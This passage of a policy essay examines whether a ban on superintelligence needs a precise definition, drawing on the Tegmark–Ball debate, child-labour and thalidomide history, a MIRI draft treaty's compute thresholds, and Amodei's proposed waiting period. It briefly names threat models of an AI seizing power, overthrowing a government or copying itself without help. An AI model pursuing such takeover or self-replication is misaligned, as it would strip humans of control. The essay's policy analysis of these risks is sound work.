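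Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised that Ball would have preferred "never". He assumed the drafters had added the conditions as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. He had signed because he thought the Statement was common sense, and said it was of course "not an actual detailed policy proposal". That description is fair, but it doesn't answer Ball's question about the conditions, since the drafters chose to include them.

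Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour. He said that people rightly called for a ban without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Mowshowitz granted this but wasn't convinced that it mattered.

### What a child was in 1833

The history supports Tegmark on the order of events, though less neatly than he suggests. In 1819 the British Parliament banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited older children to twelve hours a day. These limits were exact, but Parliament appointed no inspectors, and mill owners largely ignored the law. The campaign that revived the issue in the 1830s also made a specific demand, a ten-hour day.

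The Factory Act of 1833 covered most textile mills and created four inspectors. It kept the minimum age of nine, but England had no general registration of births until 1837, so an inspector often could not find out a child's age. The act required surgeons to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. Four years after Parliament had defined "child" in the statute, people were still looking for a usable proxy for age. In 1837 the dentist Edwin Saunders, who had examined more than a thousand children, published a pamphlet arguing that teeth were a better test.

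In the United States, Congress settled the main definitions in the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, decades after the campaign began. The Act set a general minimum age of 16, with exceptions, and defined "employ" to include letting someone work, so a factory owner couldn't claim a child was only helping her mother. Congress also barred 16- and 17-year-olds from especially hazardous jobs but left a government bureau to decide which jobs qualified. The bureau started with the manufacture of explosives in 1939.

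So campaigners can state an aim first, legislators have to define the main terms before inspectors can enforce anything, and an agency can fill in some of the rest later. Ball's reply bears on whether the later steps would work for superintelligence, not on the campaigners' right to speak. Legislators could see children working in mills, and if they set the age at 13 when it should have been 14, they could correct it a few years later. With superintelligence, they would be regulating something nobody has seen, and Tegmark himself thinks that even a single mistake could be too many.

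### Banning an outcome

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, Ball explained why he expected the definition to go wrong. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences, and is better than anyone at law and programming. He didn't think this model would be inherently dangerous, but a statute might ban it because it sounds superintelligent. A year later, in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, so a definition based on superhuman mathematics might already cover systems that people want to keep.

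Tegmark replied that the law didn't need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to persuade independent experts that a system was safe enough before they released it, as drug companies do. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said regulators should ask for evidence about all of a drug's side effects rather than ban "medicines that cause babies to be born without arms and legs", because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead.

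Thalidomide harmed roughly ten thousand babies worldwide, not over a hundred thousand in America as he claimed. Very few of them were in the United States, where Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve the drug. The true story supports his argument better, because Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market without having defined, or even foreseen, its worst effect. She was worried about nerve damage in the patients and kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety.

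Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system instead of a ban. He also doubted the comparison with other industries. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. Ball asked what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. But engineers can calculate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nobody has anything similar for an AI that might try to seize power.

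Tegmark also said that a law should "ban the outcomes that you don't want", such as an AI overthrowing the government. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who wants a ban to succeed, had criticised this approach a month before the Statement, in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. If a law prohibits whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can show that a company broke it until humans are extinct and no court can enforce it. She wanted the law to forbid earlier steps, just as European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen data.

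This objection only partly applies to Tegmark's licensing system, because the company has to make its case before release. But licensing doesn't cover an AI system that does harm during training or inside the company. Hernandez found the same gap in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits selling or using certain systems but not developing them.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, tsvibt (2024) had asked whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem when the law uses them all the time. She answered that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter. She also expected companies to treat a vague ban as multinationals treat tax law, obeying its letter while still doing most of what it was meant to prevent. She did not think a ban that companies can avoid 80% of the time was good enough.

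Her model was nuclear arms control, with its thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains neither number and doesn't define "nuclear weapon". International inspectors adopted the quantities later as working figures. The precedent supports her claim that enforcement needs exact thresholds, but not that governments must agree on them before they agree on the aim.

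### Sixteen chips and 10²⁴ operations

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like. The main limits in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concern how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Activity | Rule |
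|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only approved techniques, with written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
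| Owning computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 | Only in monitored facilities |

The limits on cluster size and total computation work together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and someone with a hidden cluster of the permitted size would make very slow progress.

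The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After *n* years, a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today with only

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ.

This drops below 10²² after a little over four years, and training on that scale needs no permission. Developers would therefore have to stop looking for better ways to train general-purpose systems, and engineers would have to stop designing better AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis could continue.

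The draft treaty defines superintelligence by its outcome, as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". On its own, this definition would fail Hernandez's test. But another clause presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to count operations, not judge whether an AI could destroy humanity. The treaty could therefore work without a crisp definition of superintelligence. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in a May 2026 interview, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (Greenberg, 2026), that people want such a definition but there is no single standard one.

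Hernandez had warned that policymakers would choose limits on computing power because these are easy to measure, and that companies would find ways around them. She suggested thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help. Scher and colleagues would also prefer such thresholds, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Even after training a model, Anthropic couldn't always decide whether it had crossed one. A count of operations is a crude proxy, but inspectors can apply it in time.

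Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, left in the text partly "to help it feel more concrete", and expect negotiators to revise them. Better numbers wouldn't fix another weakness of the draft, which is that it mostly limits training, on the assumption that the AI systems of 2025 couldn't do much to advance superintelligence simply by running. That assumption has looked weaker since Anthropic's announcement about automated research in November 2026.

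The draft also confirms much of what Ball predicted. The United States and China would govern the treaty, each with a veto. Governments would interview researchers, monitor data centres, and could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that broke the rules. The suggested conditions for lifting the ban include years of success in alignment research and the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project", which sounds much like Ball's sanctioned institution. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian government, but they think the current path is worse because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence. Ball might reject that comparison, but he could no longer say that supporters of a ban had not addressed it.

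### Did the details change anyone's mind?

Ball doesn't appear to have published a response to the draft treaty, but he did discuss the subject. He debated Tegmark and took part in an exchange with Kokotajlo in which each had to argue the other's side. Boeree announced the exchange in *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI Policy*.

Ball's debate with Tegmark suggests that he would have opposed a ban on superintelligence even if its supporters had defined it in more detail. He put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates AI. Ball worried more about a regulator blocking a useful model because it threatened jobs. He said he might have accepted a call for guarantees that AI companies should be able to make about tests of their models. He also told Wiblin that government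 in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". His question about the conditions was still a good one, and a reader who shares Tegmark's fears needs an answer just as much.

Amodei made a narrower proposal in November 2026. He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls this waiting period a speed limit and reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

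The name fits because, if each generation of AI helps to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Anyone can count the days, but the limit depends on what "much stronger" means. A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last. A legislator would need to close that loophole, perhaps by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

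The criticism that followed was mostly about other things. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. This could be a serious objection if he showed which rules would favour Anthropic, because a long wait, for example, might protect whoever is already ahead or might hurt the leader most. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic generally.

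*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had objected to Amodei's earlier essay in September. Karpf agreed that competition between AI companies makes the risks worse, but he didn't want the head of the leading company to set the pace. A more precise waiting period wouldn't address that objection, and he never suggested it would.

### Who needs the definition

A researcher who could be punished for breaking a ban needs to know beforehand what it forbids, and an inspector needs a test that works on the day of the inspection. Legislators have to define the ban's terms or appoint someone to do so. People deciding whether to sign a public statement need much less detail. They can reasonably say that nobody should build superintelligence yet without choosing between a limit of 10²³ operations and one of 10²⁴, just as someone in 1830 could oppose child labour without knowing how to verify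 a child's age.

They do need to know roughly what they are asking for. The Statement could have said that current AI systems would stay legal, if that was the intent, which would have left Krishnan and Mowshowitz less room to read it in opposite ways. It also should have answered Ball by saying who could do the research needed to lift the ban. Tegmark said in the debate that the vagueness was deliberate, since the aim was to build political will and let experts write the law afterwards. That is a good reason to leave out the thresholds but a weaker one to leave out the sanctioned institution, because some people who would sign a call for a ban might refuse if they knew that it could end with the American and Chinese governments supervising the construction of a superintelligence.
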